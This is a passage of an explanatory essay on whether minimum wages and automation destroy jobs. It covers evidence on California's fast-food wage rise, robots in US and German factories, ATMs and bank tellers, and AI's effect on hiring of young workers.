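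California ran a larger experiment in April 2024, when it raised the minimum wage at big fast-food chains from $16 to $20. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer (2025) found that fast-food employment fell by 2.7% compared with the rest of the country, or by 3.2% once they allowed for earlier trends. Their median estimate was a loss of about 18,000 jobs. Reich and Denis Sosinskiy, also in 2025, found no job losses and a price increase of about six cents on a $4 burger. The economists still disagree about which places make a fair comparison with California. Even the losses Clemens and his colleagues found are small relative to the 25% wage increase, and far short of the wholesale replacement of burger cooks.

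Customers in California paid part of the cost of the higher minimum wage. One of Flynn's readers had suggested taking the money from executives' pay instead. Flynn calculated that dividing the ExxonMobil chief executive's $40 million among the company's employees would give each of them 23 cents an hour. A calculation about an oil company doesn't settle much about fast-food restaurants, but it shows why economists usually look for the effects of a minimum wage in prices, profits and jobs.

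The best evidence linking minimum wages to automation comes from Neumark himself. In *People Versus Machines* (2018), he and Grace Lordan sorted occupations by how much of the work was routine and compared American states from 1980 to 2015. After a $1 increase in the minimum wage, the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were easy to automate fell by about 0.4 percentage points, and low-skilled workers in those jobs became more likely to be out of work later. This supports the mechanism behind Flynn's question. The effect was small on average but larger for some groups, including older manufacturing workers, whom Flynn hadn't mentioned.

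### Robots in factories

Robots have clearly taken people's jobs in factories. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared the parts of the United States whose industries were adopting robots fastest with other parts between 1990 and 2007. They used robot adoption in Europe to identify those industries, so that local conditions in America wouldn't distort the result. In an early version of their paper, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), they estimated a loss of about seven jobs for each additional robot. In the published version (2020), they lowered the estimate to about six in the area that got the robot and 3.3 across the country. The national figure is smaller because robots also make goods cheaper for people elsewhere.

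The finding made an impression partly because the economists had expected something else. A year earlier, they had thought it likely that new and better jobs would eventually restore employment and wages, according to a *New York Times* passage quoted in Wolf Street's *How Many Jobs Do Robots Destroy?* Economists at the Asilomar conference mostly believed that technological unemployment was already happening, according to the same Slate Star Codex post.

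The losses were still modest for the whole country, at about 400,000 jobs over seventeen years, and concentrated in places that make cars and other heavy goods. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that in Germany, new service jobs fully made up for the factory jobs that robots eliminated. Wolf Street repeated a prediction that the number of robots in the United States would quadruple, but it grew by only about half between 2016 and 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

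A machine can even increase the number of people in the job it partly replaces, at least for a while. According to an essay quoted by Slate Star Codex, the number of American cash machines rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of bank tellers grew from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed over a third fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The number of tellers has since fallen well below its 1980 level as customers switched to banking on their phones.

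### Software and office jobs

A year after Flynn's post, the writer Martin Ford told National Geographic that burger-flipping was among the jobs at risk, but he thought one of the largest effects would come from software rather than robots. He expected software to threaten office workers who repeatedly produce the same kinds of report, many of them college graduates.

Ford's guess has held up better than the hamburger machine. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), put the gap at 13% and named software development and customer service among the exposed jobs. Software developers are far more skilled than the workers Pournelle was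 discussing in 2002. If AI caused the gap, neither high intelligence nor an expensive education has protected people much at the start of their careers.

Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Canadian employers had also cut back on hiring young people for work that AI hardly affects, which suggests a weak economy is the cause. The American result is harder to explain by a weak economy because it compares young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI. But employers may have cut the more exposed jobs for other reasons, such as having hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

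Employers can also reduce jobs without dismissing anyone. Greenspun's *Science proves that the U.S. needs immigrant workers* quotes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, as saying that companies whose people are becoming more productive "don't need to hire more people". It also cites a *New York Times* report from October 2025 that Amazon planned to replace more than half a million jobs with robots. Most of these were jobs that Amazon expected to avoid adding as it grew. Layoff counts don't include a nineteen-year-old who would otherwise have been hired for one of them.
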